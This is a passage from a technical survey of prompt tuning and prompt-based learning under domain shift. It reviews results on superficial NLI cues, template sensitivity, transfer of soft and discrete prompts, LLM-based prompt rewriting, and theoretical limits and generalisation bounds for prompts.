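Here θᵢ is a weight during training, θᵢ* is its pretrained value and λ = 5,000 sets the strength of the penalty. α rises during training, so the penalty matters most at the start. It recovered 5 to 8 points on the challenge sets and lowered scores on the ordinary ones by less than 2 points.

This supports the idea that changing the pretrained weights is part of the problem, and does so more directly than the evidence Lester and colleagues offered for prompt tuning. But freezing the lower 18 layers helped on HANS and PAWS and hurt performance on the Scramble Test and all the ordinary tests. Neither team trained a soft prompt, so these results don't show how easily a few input vectors could make a frozen model rely on the same cue.

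#### Comparison with head-based fine-tuning

Prompt-based fine-tuning beat head-based fine-tuning by 2.2 points on HANS, 2.8 on PAWS and 0.3 on the Scramble Test. Its lead was about the same on the ordinary tests, so the template gave little protection against superficial cues.

Head-based training with much more data gives similar results. In *UNMASK* (2026), which presents a method for finding superficial cues automatically, an ordinarily fine-tuned BERT-base scored 84.6% on MNLI and 52.4% on HANS. On misleading pairs with rearranged words it scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for the prompt-based RoBERTa in Kavumba and colleagues' experiment. Training the model to discount the cues that the method found raised its score on these pairs to 54.3%, but the spread between runs was 18.9 points.

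### Irrelevant and misleading templates

Schick and Schütze argued that templates help by telling the model what the task is. If so, a bad instruction should slow learning. Webson and Pavlick (2021) tested this in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, using RTE and more than 30 hand-written templates, some deliberately useless.

The table gives median accuracy for three models: ALBERT (235 million weights), T0 (3 billion weights) and T5 (11 billion weights). T0 is a T5 model already trained on many tasks phrased as prompts. ALBERT and T0 had 32 training examples and T5 had 16.

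| Kind of template | Text added to the sentence pair | ALBERT | T0 | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructive | "Are we justified in saying that…?" | 70.2 | 75.5 | 66.8 |
| Irrelevant | "Single-family zoning is bad for American cities." | 72.9 | 76.0 | 64.3 |
| Misleading, related task | "Can that be paraphrased as…?" | 65.2 | 74.9 | 59.6 |
| Misleading, unrelated task | "Is this a sports news?" | 70.8 | 72.6 | 59.9 |
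| Empty | None | 63.2 | 69.7 | 55.6 |

Irrelevant templates worked about as well as instructive ones for every model. With misleading templates, T5 lost about 7 points, while ALBERT lost 5 with one kind and nothing with the other. The models did worst with no added text, so they weren't ignoring the templates altogether.

Label words had a larger effect. Swapping "yes" and "no" lowered ALBERT's median accuracy by 22.2 points with 32 examples. A misleading template with "yes" and "no" often beat an instructive one with arbitrary label words such as "cat" and "dog". These results fit Le Scao and Rush's finding that the meaning of label words matters most when there is little data. They also suggest that, with small training sets, much of the benefit of prompting comes from the label words rather than the task description.

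Webson and Pavlick assumed that people would do badly with irrelevant instructions. A follow-up, *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023), tested this by giving the same kinds of template to paid participants. When the added text was a remark about Middle English, people still judged whether the second sentence followed from the first and got 79% right. Four models scored between 67% and 83%, so a model that copes with an irrelevant template is behaving much as people do.

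People and most of the models still responded differently to misleading templates. The researchers chose sentence pairs for which the task stated in the template and the entailment task have opposite answers. When asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, people answered that question, while the models tended to judge entailment. Across all the misleading templates, GPT-4 followed the stated task more often than the older models, though its results varied a lot.

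### How often misleading examples occur

Test sets like HANS can make a model look worse than it would be in ordinary use. If overlap were misleading in 5% of the high-overlap pairs found in ordinary use, the MNLI-trained model's scores would give it an accuracy of 0.95 × 98.7 + 0.05 × 7.4 ≈ 94.1% on those pairs. On HANS, where overlap is misleading in half the pairs, the same model gets 53%. Natural shifts, like those in Calderon and colleagues' study, are a milder test.

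A cue can also exist in a dataset without a model depending on it. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) removed the premises from MNLI's test pairs and gave the hypotheses to a RoBERTa model trained on complete pairs. The model scored 35.2%, about the same as always choosing the most common class. A model that relied mainly on cues in the hypotheses should have done better. But a missing premise is an unusual input, and the model may have defaulted to one label. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) cites another study of RoBERTa, on SNLI and one other dataset, that also found no reliance on the hypothesis alone.

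Comparisons with people can also exaggerate a model's weakness. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025) repeated a test of deliberately tricky sentences on which people had done much better than models. People kept their advantage only when they could look back at the sentence while answering, and otherwise scored below GPT-4.

These points weaken HANS as a forecast of average accuracy, but misleading examples may be common in some domains even if they are rare in MNLI. A program that checks summaries against the original articles would probably encounter many, since a false summary tends to reuse the article's words. A score on MNLI gives no information about how common misleading examples are in the target domain.

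### Models from 2025 and 2026

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, looked for superficial cues in eight large models, most of them released in 2025 or 2026. They deleted every noun from the test sentences and measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived:

R = 100 × (score on damaged text − chance) / (score on intact text − chance)

OLMo 3 32B scored 89.3% on intact MNLI pairs, 56.0 points above the 33.3% expected by chance. Without nouns, it kept 70% of that advantage, so it still scored about 72.5%. On ANLI's adversarial pairs, it kept only 19%. The seven models that answered directly kept 36–70% of their advantage on MNLI and 14–29% on ANLI. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, but the researchers tested it on only 400 items per task.

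One explanation is that the models had memorised MNLI during pre-training. To test this, the researchers used 316 new pairs based on Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. About half imitated MNLI's style, and the rest avoided its best-known cues. With nouns removed, all eight models kept more of their advantage on the MNLI-style pairs (50–75%) than on the others (37–57%). With only nouns and verbs left, and so without words like "not", all seven models tested kept more of their advantage on the other pairs. Because the models had never seen these sentences, memorisation can't explain the pattern.

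The same models scored 93–98% on the intact pairs written without the cues. They seem able to use a cue when one is available, but they don't need it. The evidence is limited because the new pairs were easy, most had only one human annotator, and the cue-free hypotheses were longer.

Scores on ANLI have also improved since 2023, when the models in Yuan and colleagues' study did little better than guessing. The eight models in the 2026 study averaged between 51% and 78% over ANLI's three rounds, without any training on the task.

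Newer benchmarks also contain superficial cues. In *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) found that simple classifiers trained on features such as word counts could predict the right answers in several of 19 benchmarks for large models. It was unclear whether the large models use the same patterns. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that models generally scored higher on datasets with shorter sentences and more word overlap, though shorter texts may also be easier to understand.

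Researchers still use HANS to check newer models. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) includes 300 HANS pairs in an audit of seven open models that return probabilities for a fixed list of answers. These models give no reasons with their answers, so it is harder to notice when they rely on a cue like word overlap.

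## Experiments that move a finished prompt to new data or a new model

Fine-tuning spreads what a model learns across all its weights, but a prompt is separate from the weights and can be reused elsewhere. A soft prompt trained on restaurant reviews can be tested on laptop reviews, and a written prompt can be tested on a different model. Such tests give some idea of whether a prompt describes its task or only fits the examples used to make it.

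Some researchers reuse a prompt unchanged, which tests it under domain shift. Others use it as a starting point and continue training it on labelled examples from the new dataset. If that works, the old prompt was a useful place to start, but it might have failed without the extra training.

### Soft prompts as starting points

In *SPoT*, Vu, Lester and colleagues (2021) trained a soft prompt of 100 vectors on one or more source tasks, then continued training a copy of it on each target task. The T5 model stayed frozen throughout. The table gives average scores on the GLUE and SuperGLUE collections for T5-base, which has 220 million weights.

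| Source of the starting prompt | Training steps on the target | GLUE | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30,000 | 78.4 | 63.1 |
| None | 262,144 | 81.2 | 66.6 |
| The GLUE tasks | 262,144 | 82.8 | 73.2 |
| MNLI only | 262,144 | 82.5 | 72.6 |
| SQuAD only | 262,144 | 82.2 | 72.0 |
| Unlabelled web text | 262,144 | 82.0 | 67.7 |
| Translation | 262,144 | 82.4 | 65.3 |
| Web text and 55 labelled datasets | 262,144 | 81.8 | 67.9 |

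The paper's main reported gains, 4.4 points on GLUE and 10.1 on SuperGLUE, use the first row as the baseline. The gains fall to 1.6 and 6.6 points when the baseline prompts train for just as long on the target. The choice of source mattered more than the amount of source data. MNLI alone did almost as well as all the GLUE tasks, while mixing in every available dataset lost most of the benefit on SuperGLUE. With the largest T5, the main reported gain on SuperGLUE was only 2.4 points, so the starting prompt is another setting that matters less as models grow.

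To find out which sources help which targets, Vu and colleagues tried all 160 pairings of 16 large source tasks with 10 small target tasks, again on T5-base. Prompts from three training runs per source gave them 48 starting points for each target. The best of the 48 raised the average target score from 74.7 to 80.7, but they chose it using the same validation data they report, so the gain is probably overstated. The biggest improvement was from MNLI to CB, where the score rose from 92.7 to 97.0. CB's validation set has only 56 examples, so that rise amounts to two or three more correct answers.

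They also tried to predict good sources without testing them all, by comparing the cosine similarity of prompts saved after 10,000 training steps on each task. Similar tasks had similar prompts, and trying only the 15 most similar prompts kept about 90% of the gain from trying all 48. But similarity correlated significantly with the gain on only four of the ten targets. A prompt from MNLI cut the error on BoolQ by 19% even though the two tasks' prompts had a similarity of just 0.4.

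QNLI is a sentence-pair task built from SQuAD, so the two share their text, but their prompts were not especially similar. Vu and colleagues conclude that prompt vectors depend more on the type of task than on the domain. If that held generally, a soft prompt should transfer better to a new domain than to a new task.

### Soft prompts reused without further training

Su, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested this more directly in *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing*. They trained soft prompts for 17 tasks of six types and tried each prompt on the other tasks without further training. The sentiment tasks, for instance, covered films, restaurants, laptops and tweets.

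Prompts generally worked well on other tasks of the same type. With the largest T5, a prompt trained on restaurant reviews even did better on laptop reviews than a prompt trained on laptop reviews, probably because there was more restaurant data. On tasks of a different type, most prompts did about as badly as random vectors. Different label words were not the main reason, since transfer between types generally didn't improve when the researchers replaced the label words of every task with the numbers 1, 2 and so on.

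This supports the idea that a soft prompt trained for a task in one domain can work in another. But the experiment doesn't include fine-tuned models, which also tend to transfer between sentiment datasets, so it is not evidence that soft prompts transfer better.

Su and colleagues also used the prompts as starting points for training. With the largest T5, this raised the score on 13 of 17 tasks, by as much as 8.3 points, and lowered it on the other four. Some of these changes are within the noise, since the paper lists the ordinary prompt-tuned T5 at 76.2 on tweets in one table and 72.5 in another. Training usually finished sooner than with ordinary prompt tuning, and on a few tasks it was 25 to 50 times as fast. With RoBERTa-large, it was 0.7 to 1.9 times as fast.

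#### From one model to another

A soft prompt doesn't work on a different model, because each model has its own embeddings. Su and colleagues therefore trained a small network, a projector, to convert prompts for RoBERTa-large into prompts for the largest T5. It joins all 100 vectors into one long vector P and computes:

P_new = W₂ · σ(W₁P + b₁) + b₂

Here σ is a nonlinear function and the Ws and bs are trained. One training method made the projector's output as close as possible to a prompt already trained on T5 for the same task. The resulting projector reproduced that prompt but was useless for all other tasks. The other method ran T5 with the converted prompt and adjusted the projector to raise the probability of the correct labels. The table gives T5's accuracy with the second method.

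| Task | Random prompt | Projector trained on laptop reviews | Projector trained on MNLI | Prompt trained on T5 for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | 17.0 | 85.7 | 17.0 | 88.1 |
| SST-2 film reviews | 49.0 | 89.3 | 48.8 | 97.4 |
| Tweets | 15.5 | 58.4 | 16.0 | 72.5 |
| SNLI | 31.9 | 33.6 | 88.2 | 93.4 |
| QNLI | 49.3 | 50.7 | 82.7 | 95.2 |

A projector trained on one sentiment task worked on the others. The one trained on MNLI worked on SNLI and QNLI, the two tasks of the same type, but on the paraphrase tasks it did about as badly as a random prompt. It's unclear how much of this came from the RoBERTa prompts. With the sizes the paper lists, the projector has about 157 million weights, compared with 102,400 numbers in the prompt. It may have learned to output a good sentiment prompt for T5, whatever sentiment prompt it received. Feeding random vectors to the trained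 projector would test this.

#### Predicting transfer from the model's response

Two soft prompts can differ as vectors but have much the same effect, so Su and colleagues also compared the neurons each prompt activated. They gave the model a soft prompt with no input text, recorded which neurons in its top three layers were active, and used the overlap between two prompts' active neurons as a measure of similarity.

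On RoBERTa-large, this overlap in activated neurons had a rank correlation of 0.50 with how well prompts transferred, compared with 0.45 for the best measure based on the prompt vectors. On the largest T5, the correlations were 0.37 and 0.34. The researchers suspect that many neurons in a large model can do the same job, so two equally good prompts may activate different ones. Neither measure is accurate enough to replace testing a prompt on some labelled examples.

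### Pre-training the prompt

With little data, the prompt's initial values matter even for a very large model. *PPT* (Gu, Han and colleagues, 2021) tested the largest T5 with 32 training examples per task. Prompt tuning did much worse than fine-tuning, and initializing the prompt with the embeddings of real words, a standard remedy, mostly lowered the scores further.

The soft prompt was pre-trained on tasks made from 10 GB of web text. For sentence-pair tasks, the frozen model had to judge whether two sentences were neighbours, came from different parts of one document, or came from different documents. For sentiment tasks, a small classifier labelled sentences from the web text, and the soft prompt learned to reproduce its labels. The table gives accuracy for every task except CB, for which it gives F1.

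| Training examples | Method | SST-2 | BoolQ | RTE | CB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | Fine-tuning | 91.4 | 80.8 | 64.1 | 86.5 |
| 32 | Prompt tuning | 70.5 | 61.0 | 53.5 | 50.7 |
| 32 | Prompt tuning with a written template | 87.6 | 79.8 | 56.8 | 66.5 |
| 32 | Pre-trained prompt | 93.5 | 66.4 | 58.9 | 71.2 |
| 32 | Pre-trained prompt with a written template | 93.8 | 82.0 | 59.8 | 73.2 |
| All | Fine-tuning | 96.1 | 90.9 | 89.8 | 94.6 |
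| All | Prompt tuning | 96.8 | 89.4 | 88.0 | 94.3 |
| All | Pre-trained prompt | 96.9 | 89.3 | 89.6 | 93.7 |

Pre-training the prompt helped a lot with 32 examples and hardly at all with the full datasets. On BoolQ, adding a written template helped more than pre-training. The large gain on SST-2 also depended on labelled data from elsewhere. The classifier that labelled the web sentences had learned from Yelp reviews, so the prompt in effect carried sentiment knowledge from business reviews to film reviews. Ordinary prompt tuning was very unstable on SST-2, with a standard deviation of 15.5 points, compared with 0.3 for the pre-trained prompt.

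### Searching for the words of a prompt

A discrete prompt is easier to move to a new model because any model can take its words as input. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) searches for such a prompt using the model's gradients. Prompt tuning uses the gradient to adjust a vector in small steps. A word can't be adjusted that way, so *AutoPrompt* uses the gradient to look for a replacement word whose vector lies in the right direction.

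If G is the gradient of the correct labels' log-probability at one position in the prompt, the effect of putting word w there is approximately:

change in log-probability ≈ (embedding of w − embedding of the current word) · G

The current word is the same for every candidate, so the search only has to compare the products of G with each word's embedding. Suppose that G is (2, −1). A word with the embedding (0.6, 0.1) scores 1.1 and one with (0.2, 0.5) scores −0.1, so the first is the better candidate. The approximation is reliable only for small changes, and replacing a word is a large one, so the search then tries out the best candidates:

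```
fill every prompt position with the mask marker

repeat:
    choose a position in the prompt
    G = gradient at that position on a batch of labelled examples
    for every word in the vocabulary:
        score = embedding of the word · G
    keep the 10 to 100 words with the highest scores
    try each of them in the prompt on a second batch
    keep the word that makes the correct labels most probable

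return the prompt that did best on held-out examples
```

The method also chooses the label words. It trains a simple classifier on the model's vector at the blank, then picks the vocabulary words that the classifier scores highest for each class.

For film-review sentences and RoBERTa-large, the best template was "[X] atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally [Z]." It scored 91.4% on SST-2, compared with 85.2% for "[X] this movie was [Z]." and 96.7% for a fine-tuned model. Two of its words, "atmosphere" and "dialogue", are common in writing about films. A search on film reviews can select such words even if they would not help with reviews of kitchen equipment.

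### Discrete prompts on a second dataset

Ishibashi, Bollegala and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Discrete Prompts*, moved AutoPrompt's prompts between CB and MNLI, which have the same task and three labels. They searched for prompts for RoBERTa-large using 200 examples from one dataset and tested them on both, averaging the results over four samples of training data.

The comparison baseline used a hand-written template but also trained all of the model's weights, so it is prompt-based fine-tuning rather than a hand-written prompt for a frozen model. The drops in the table are calculated from the reported accuracy figures.

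| Method | Move | Source model or prompt at home | After the move | Target model or prompt at home | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt | CB to MNLI | 68.3 | 36.1 | 37.7 | 32.2 | 1.6 |
| AutoPrompt | MNLI to CB | 37.7 | 42.9 | 68.3 | −5.2 | 25.4 |
| Prompt-based fine-tuning | CB to MNLI | 95.1 | 43.4 | 65.5 | 51.7 | 22.1 |
| Prompt-based fine-tuning | MNLI to CB | 65.5 | 43.8 | 95.1 | 21.7 | 51.3 |

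When the AutoPrompt prompt was moved from CB to MNLI, accuracy fell 32 points by one measure, but the target drop was only 1.6 points. The small target drop is not evidence of robustness, because the search had failed on MNLI even without domain shift. A prompt found on MNLI itself scored only 37.7%, and guessing among three classes gives 33.3%.

The paper measures the share of accuracy lost, and it reports a 12% loss for AutoPrompt's move from MNLI to CB, although the score rose from 37.7 to 42.9. Always choosing CB's most common label, which about half of its pairs have, would still have scored higher.

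The prompt-based fine-tuned model also failed to transfer, falling from 95.1% on CB to 43.4% on MNLI. The odd wording of searched prompts and the freezing of the model therefore can't be the only causes of poor transfer. Label shift may explain part of the drop, because only about 6% of CB's pairs are neutral, compared with a third of MNLI's. A model that has learned never to predict "neutral" can't score more than about 67% on MNLI.

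In the SPoT experiments, MNLI was the best source for CB. The prompt was trained on all of MNLI and then on CB itself, so the two results are compatible.

#### Shuffled and deleted words

If a searched prompt worked like an instruction, small edits should do little harm. Ishibashi and colleagues shuffled the ten words of each AutoPrompt prompt, and accuracy on CB fell from 68.3% to 54.2%. Shuffling the hand-written template lowered accuracy only from 95.1% to 92.7%. But that template contains only a question mark, a vertical bar and a comma besides the blank and the two sentences, so the experiment compares shuffling words with shuffling punctuation.

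Deleting one of the ten words lowered AutoPrompt's score on CB by 3 to 9 points, depending on the word's position, and deleting seven lowered it by 11 to 17. The paper's abstract describes the prompts as highly sensitive to deletion, but its conclusion calls them relatively robust to it. The CB results fit the abstract better. On MNLI most edits changed the score by less than 2 points, but the prompt barely beat guessing there, so its score had little room to fall.

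They also rewrote some test sentences so that the correct label changed. On CB, the fine-tuned model fell from 95.5% to 41.8% and AutoPrompt fell from 54.5% to 42.3%. The two ended up with almost the same score, though the researchers describe AutoPrompt as more robust here. On MNLI, the fine-tuned model dropped more than AutoPrompt but still scored 22 points higher.

#### Hand-written prompts

Choosing the best of many prompts on one dataset can cause the same problem, even if every prompt is handwritten. In *The language of prompting*, Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023) wrote 550 prompts that differed in grammar or word choice and tested them on five models and six datasets, without training or solved examples.

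For one small model, OPT-IML with 1.3 billion weights, the best prompt on IMDB film reviews was "This movie review makes people want to watch this movie." It scored 97.6% on IMDB, but on SST it scored barely above the 50% expected from guessing, even though the model had already trained on both datasets. With 500 test examples per dataset, the sampling error is only a point or two, which is too small to explain the drop.

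The model did well on both IMDB and SST when prompts were phrased as questions, averaging 92.2% and 92.8%. Prompts phrased as statements averaged 91.9% on IMDB but only 64.3% on SST, a weakness that could not be seen from the IMDB results alone. Prompts also transferred poorly between models, with many drops of more than 20 points on the two film datasets.

Leidinger and colleagues found that a prompt's length, how common or ambiguous its words were, and how predictable its text was to the model did not predict its success across models and datasets. Rare words such as "appraisal" sometimes worked better than ordinary ones such as "review". They recommend using held-out examples to choose a prompt for each model and dataset, which is sensible but requires labelled data from the target domain.

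### Prompts rewritten by a language model

Newer methods usually have a language model rewrite the prompt. One model runs the current prompt on a few training examples, a stronger model criticises the mistakes, and the criticism guides the next version. TextGrad, the best known of these methods, calls this criticism a "textual gradient", although it is ordinary text.

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, argue that this process overfits in a particular way. Each mistake tends to add another rule, so the prompt gets longer, and many of the rules cover only the example that prompted them. In a task about counting objects, a rule to list every item before counting is useful for all inputs. A rule that tomatoes count as vegetables helps with very few. The researchers combine the two problems in one quantity:

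inefficiency = (number of tokens in the prompt) × (1 − average scope of its rules)

Scope is the share of inputs, from 0 to 1, to which a rule is relevant. A prompt of 100 tokens with an average scope of 0.8 has an inefficiency of 20, and one of 350 tokens with a scope of 0.4 has 210. In principle the method minimises:

training error + λ · inefficiency

No one can compute scope exactly, so TextReg approximates this penalty with instructions to the rewriting model:

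1. It sorts each criticism into a general rule, a patch for one case or a matter of style, and discards the last two. A running list of earlier rules helps, since a rule that keeps coming up is more likely to be general.
2. After each rewrite, it checks whether the prompt has grown by more than 20% and asks a model whether the rules have become narrower. If so, it writes an instruction to shorten or generalise the prompt.
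3. The next rewrite has to fix the mistakes first and follow that instruction where possible.

#### Tests on harder problems

The researchers optimised prompts on puzzles with three objects and tested them on versions with five and seven. In one kind of puzzle the model deduces an order from clues, and in the other it tracks objects as people swap them. They also optimised prompts on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested them on two other arithmetic sets, SVAMP and MultiArith. Each optimisation used 36 training examples.

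The table gives accuracy averaged over four test models, all from 2024 with at most 8 billion weights. The unoptimised prompt asks the model to think step by step. TextReg makes about twice as many calls to the rewriting model as TextGrad, so for the puzzles the researchers also ran TextGrad with a matching number of calls.

| Target | Unoptimised prompt | TextGrad | TextGrad, matched calls | TextReg |
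|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering, 5 objects | 55.2 | 49.8 | 54.9 | 56.9 |
| Ordering, 7 objects | 49.3 | 46.1 | 50.1 | 51.5 |
| Tracking, 5 objects | 56.5 | 59.4 | 63.0 | 68.4 |
| Tracking, 7 objects | 52.0 | 57.7 | 63.6 | 64.1 |
| SVAMP | 87.4 | 84.5 | – | 87.0 |
| MultiArith | 95.6 | 93.3 | – | 95.7 |

TextGrad's prompts did worse than the unoptimised prompt on four of the six targets, and in 14 of the 24 individual combinations of model and target. On the three-object ordering puzzles used for optimisation, TextGrad had raised accuracy from 91.0% to 92.2%, so a test on the source alone would have shown a small improvement.

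TextReg scored below the unoptimised prompt in only two of the 24 combinations. It led TextGrad on the puzzles by 5.4 to 9.0 points, but by only 0.5 to 5.4 when TextGrad had as many calls as TextReg. TextReg improved on the unoptimised prompt by about 12 points on the tracking puzzles and 2 on the ordering puzzles, but did not improve on it in arithmetic.

Prompt length is only part of the explanation. On the seven-object puzzles, TextGrad's prompts grew from 41 tokens to 351, and accuracy on two of the models fell slightly, from 42.0% to 39.8%. TextReg's prompts reached 160 tokens and 47.0% accuracy. Another method, REVOLVE, produced shorter prompts than TextReg, at 131 tokens, but reached only 43.9%. Theoretical guarantees for short prompts usually concern new examples from the same source, so they would not settle whether shorter prompts transfer better.

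These tests changed the model as well as the data. The researchers had optimised every prompt using Qwen2.5-7B, which was not one of the four test models. When they used Llama 3 8B for both optimisation and testing, TextGrad's accuracy on the seven-object tracking puzzles rose from 38.0% to 47.6%, and TextReg's rose from 48.3% to 50.8%. Most of TextGrad's disadvantage on Llama 3 8B therefore came from moving the prompts between models. With Phi-3.5-mini, using the same model for both steps made little difference.

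The advantage was also smaller on a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. TextReg beat TextGrad by 1.0 and 2.2 points on the ordering puzzles and by 1.5 points on both tracking puzzles, where TextGrad already scored at least 95%.

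## What theory says a prompt can do, and whether the effect should carry over

Experiments on prompts under domain shift often disagree, and it is hard to tell which results would hold for another model or dataset. Proofs can be more general, but only where their assumptions hold. Most proofs about prompts assume a very small model, a specially built one, or test data from the same source as the training data.

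### How a prefix changes attention

In an attention layer, the output at each position is a weighted average of the values of the words that position can attend to. Suppose the last position in "The battery died" gives the three words scores of 1, 6 and 3. Their weights are then 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. If the words' values are (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 4), the output is (1.2, 1.2).

Now add one trained vector before the text, with a score of 10 and a value of (4, −2). The scores add up to 20 instead of 10, so the new vector takes half of the attention and the words' shares fall to 0.05, 0.3 and 0.15. The output becomes:

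0.5 × (4, −2) + 0.5 × (1.2, 1.2) = (2.6, −0.4)

"Battery" still gets twice as much attention as "died". Petrov, Torr and Bibi, in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, prove that this is true of any prefix. If a is the share of attention that a position gives to a one-vector prefix, then:

new output = a × (value of the prefix) + (1 − a) × (old output)

The prefix's value is the same for every input, and the input affects only a. Training the layer's weights can change the scores themselves, so that "died" gets more attention than "battery".

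A longer prefix could push the output in more directions if different inputs attended to different prefix vectors. But Petrov and colleagues found that every input spread its attention over a trained prefix in nearly the same way. Li and Liang also found that lengthening the prefix stopped helping at about 200 positions for summarisation and 10 for describing tables.

The limit applies to one layer at a time. The changed output goes into the next layer, where it can alter which words attend to which. For two consecutive attention layers, Petrov and colleagues show that the prefix adds terms to each attention score that each depend on only one of the two words. Weight training can also change the term that depends on both words together. This calculation leaves out the other parts of a transformer, so it supports the same conclusion for deep models but does not prove it.

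#### Choosing among existing skills

Petrov and colleagues tested the idea on small transformers they had trained on number tasks. The table gives the share of sequences each method got completely right.

| Pretraining tasks | New task | Prefix tuning | Training weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort ascending | Sort descending | 0% | 85% (full fine-tuning) |
| Sort ascending, sort descending, add 1, add 2 | Any one of the four | 90–98% | – |
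| The same four | Sort ascending, then add 1 | 93% | – |
| The same four | Count how often each number occurs | 0% | 92% (LoRA) |

In the last row, both methods trained the same number of values, so the size of the prefix doesn't explain the failure. The prefix could select a skill the model already had, or combine two such skills, but it could not teach the model a new one.

There is some evidence of this in a real language model. According to *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prefix trained on a GPT-2 with random weights barely beat always guessing the most common class. It seems to have learned which class was most common, so even a weak prefix can carry over the source's label proportions.

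Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* by treating a pretrained model as a Bayesian predictor, which starts with a probability for each task it might face and updates these probabilities as it reads. In this view, a prompt is evidence that can make a known task more probable but cannot raise the probability of a task that started at zero, so some target tasks require changes to the weights.

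If prompts work in large models by selecting skills learned in pre-training, there is reason to expect them to transfer. Such a skill was probably learned from many kinds of text, so a prompt that selects it should work beyond the source domain. But the prompt might select the wrong skill. A pretrained model can also check whether two sentences share words, which often gives the right answer on MNLI. Petrov and colleagues did not test their models under domain shift, and they leave open how far the limits they identify apply to large pretrained models.

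### Models built to obey their prompts

Some proofs, by contrast, appear to show that a prompt can make a frozen model do almost anything. In *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) prove that for any chosen accuracy, there is a transformer that can approximate any function whose output doesn't change too fast, given the right soft prompt.

The proof rounds all inputs and outputs to a grid. If the input and output are each one number and the grid has ten values, there are 10¹⁰ possible functions. Wang and colleagues construct a transformer that contains all of them, and the prompt gives the number of the function to run. Pre-training does not produce such a transformer. The prompts can also be enormous. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) cites a construction that needs a prompt of more than 10^(10^640) neurons to memorise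 two tiny examples.

Petrov and colleagues show a similar gap between soft prompts and text prompts. With a vocabulary of three words, there are 3³ = 27 ways to assign a one-word reply to each one-word input. One-word text prompts can select at most three of them, because only three such prompts exist, while a single trained vector can select any of the 27 if the transformer is built for it. So what a soft prompt can achieve depends more on the pretrained weights than on the form of the prompt.

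#### Two examples that no prompt can fit

Wang and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, there are two training examples that no soft prompt, however long, can make an ordinary one-layer transformer fit. Both inputs end in the same word, but the correct output for that word is different in each.

A simple case shows why. Suppose the outputs for the shared word without a prompt are (0, 0) in the first text and (0, 1) in the second, and the task needs (1, 0) and (1, 1). The prompt contributes the same vector p to both outputs, because the shared word mixes the prompt's values in the same way in both texts. Mixing p with (0, 0) gives (1, 0) only if p's second coordinate is 0, while mixing p with (0, 1) gives (1, 1) only if that coordinate is 1, so no prompt can produce both outputs. A longer prompt can change p, but it doesn't help because both texts still share the same p.

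Wang and colleagues built three such datasets and trained on them. Lengthening the prompt past a certain point did not reduce the error, but fine-tuning the rest of the layer or using LoRA brought it almost to zero.

They also construct datasets of n examples that a one-layer model needs at least n prompt vectors to memorise. They suggest that this partly explains why LoRA often does better with the same number of parameters. However, their bound for LoRA grows with n at the same rate, so the proof doesn't show that LoRA needs fewer parameters. Real tasks also have patterns, which is why 100 vectors were enough for T5 to learn from far more than 100 examples.

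Being unable to memorise training data could even help under domain shift, because the method would be less able to fit quirks of the source domain. Lester and colleagues suggested something similar about prompt tuning, but Wang and colleagues measured only how well each method fitted its training data.

#### Very long text prompts

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, study prompts made of ordinary tokens. They prove that if a prompt is long enough compared with the question and answer, a transformer gives nearly the same answer to all questions with the same length and final token, because the prompt has much more influence on the output than the question does.

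They illustrate this with 90 competition mathematics problems. GPT-OSS-120B solved 59 without a prompt, 84 when it had a short outline of that problem's solution, and 77 when the prompt contained the outlines for all 90. The outlines gave away the main idea of each solution, so the useful comparison is between 84 and 77. The drop fits the theorem, but the model may also just have had trouble finding the right outline.

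### New examples from the same source

Someone who tries many prompts on a few examples may find one that does well by luck. The risk grows with the number of candidates, and there are more long prompts than short ones. A vocabulary of T tokens allows at most (T + 1)^L prompts of up to L tokens.

Yu and colleagues use this count to limit the gap between a prompt's success rate on N sampled examples and its success rate on the whole source. A success means that the model gives the right answer a probability above some threshold. With probability at least 1 − δ, every prompt of up to L tokens satisfies:

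gap ≤ [ √(8L · ln(T + 1)) + √(0.5 · ln(1/δ)) ] / √N

For a ten-token prompt, a vocabulary of 30,000 and δ = 0.05, the numerator is 28.7 + 1.2 = 29.9, so guaranteeing a gap of at most 10 points requires about 90,000 examples. The TextReg experiments produced 160-token prompts from 36 examples. For these, the formula gives a limit of over 1,900 points, which is too large to rule anything out.

#### Why the bound is tight

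Yu and colleagues show that any general guarantee requires the sample to grow in proportion to the prompt's length. Their proof uses a large set of questions and a different prompt for every possible sample of N questions. They construct a transformer that uses each prompt to identify its sample, then answers the questions in that sample correctly and the others incorrectly, so the prompt scores perfectly on its own sample but fails nearly everywhere else.

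A short prompt can do this. With 36 examples and the same vocabulary, 16 tokens are enough to make the gap at least 90 points with 90% probability.

"Tight" here refers only to how the required sample size grows. For a ten-token prompt, the proof guarantees a gap below 10 points with 90,000 examples and constructs a case that fails with 23, but it doesn't settle what happens in between. The transformer that fails was built for the proof, and there is no reason to expect a real pretrained model to treat a prompt as the name of a sample.

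#### Tighter bounds for natural prompts

Yu and colleagues describe their bound as the first on generalisation for prompting, as far as they know. Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, had already published a bound based on prompt length:

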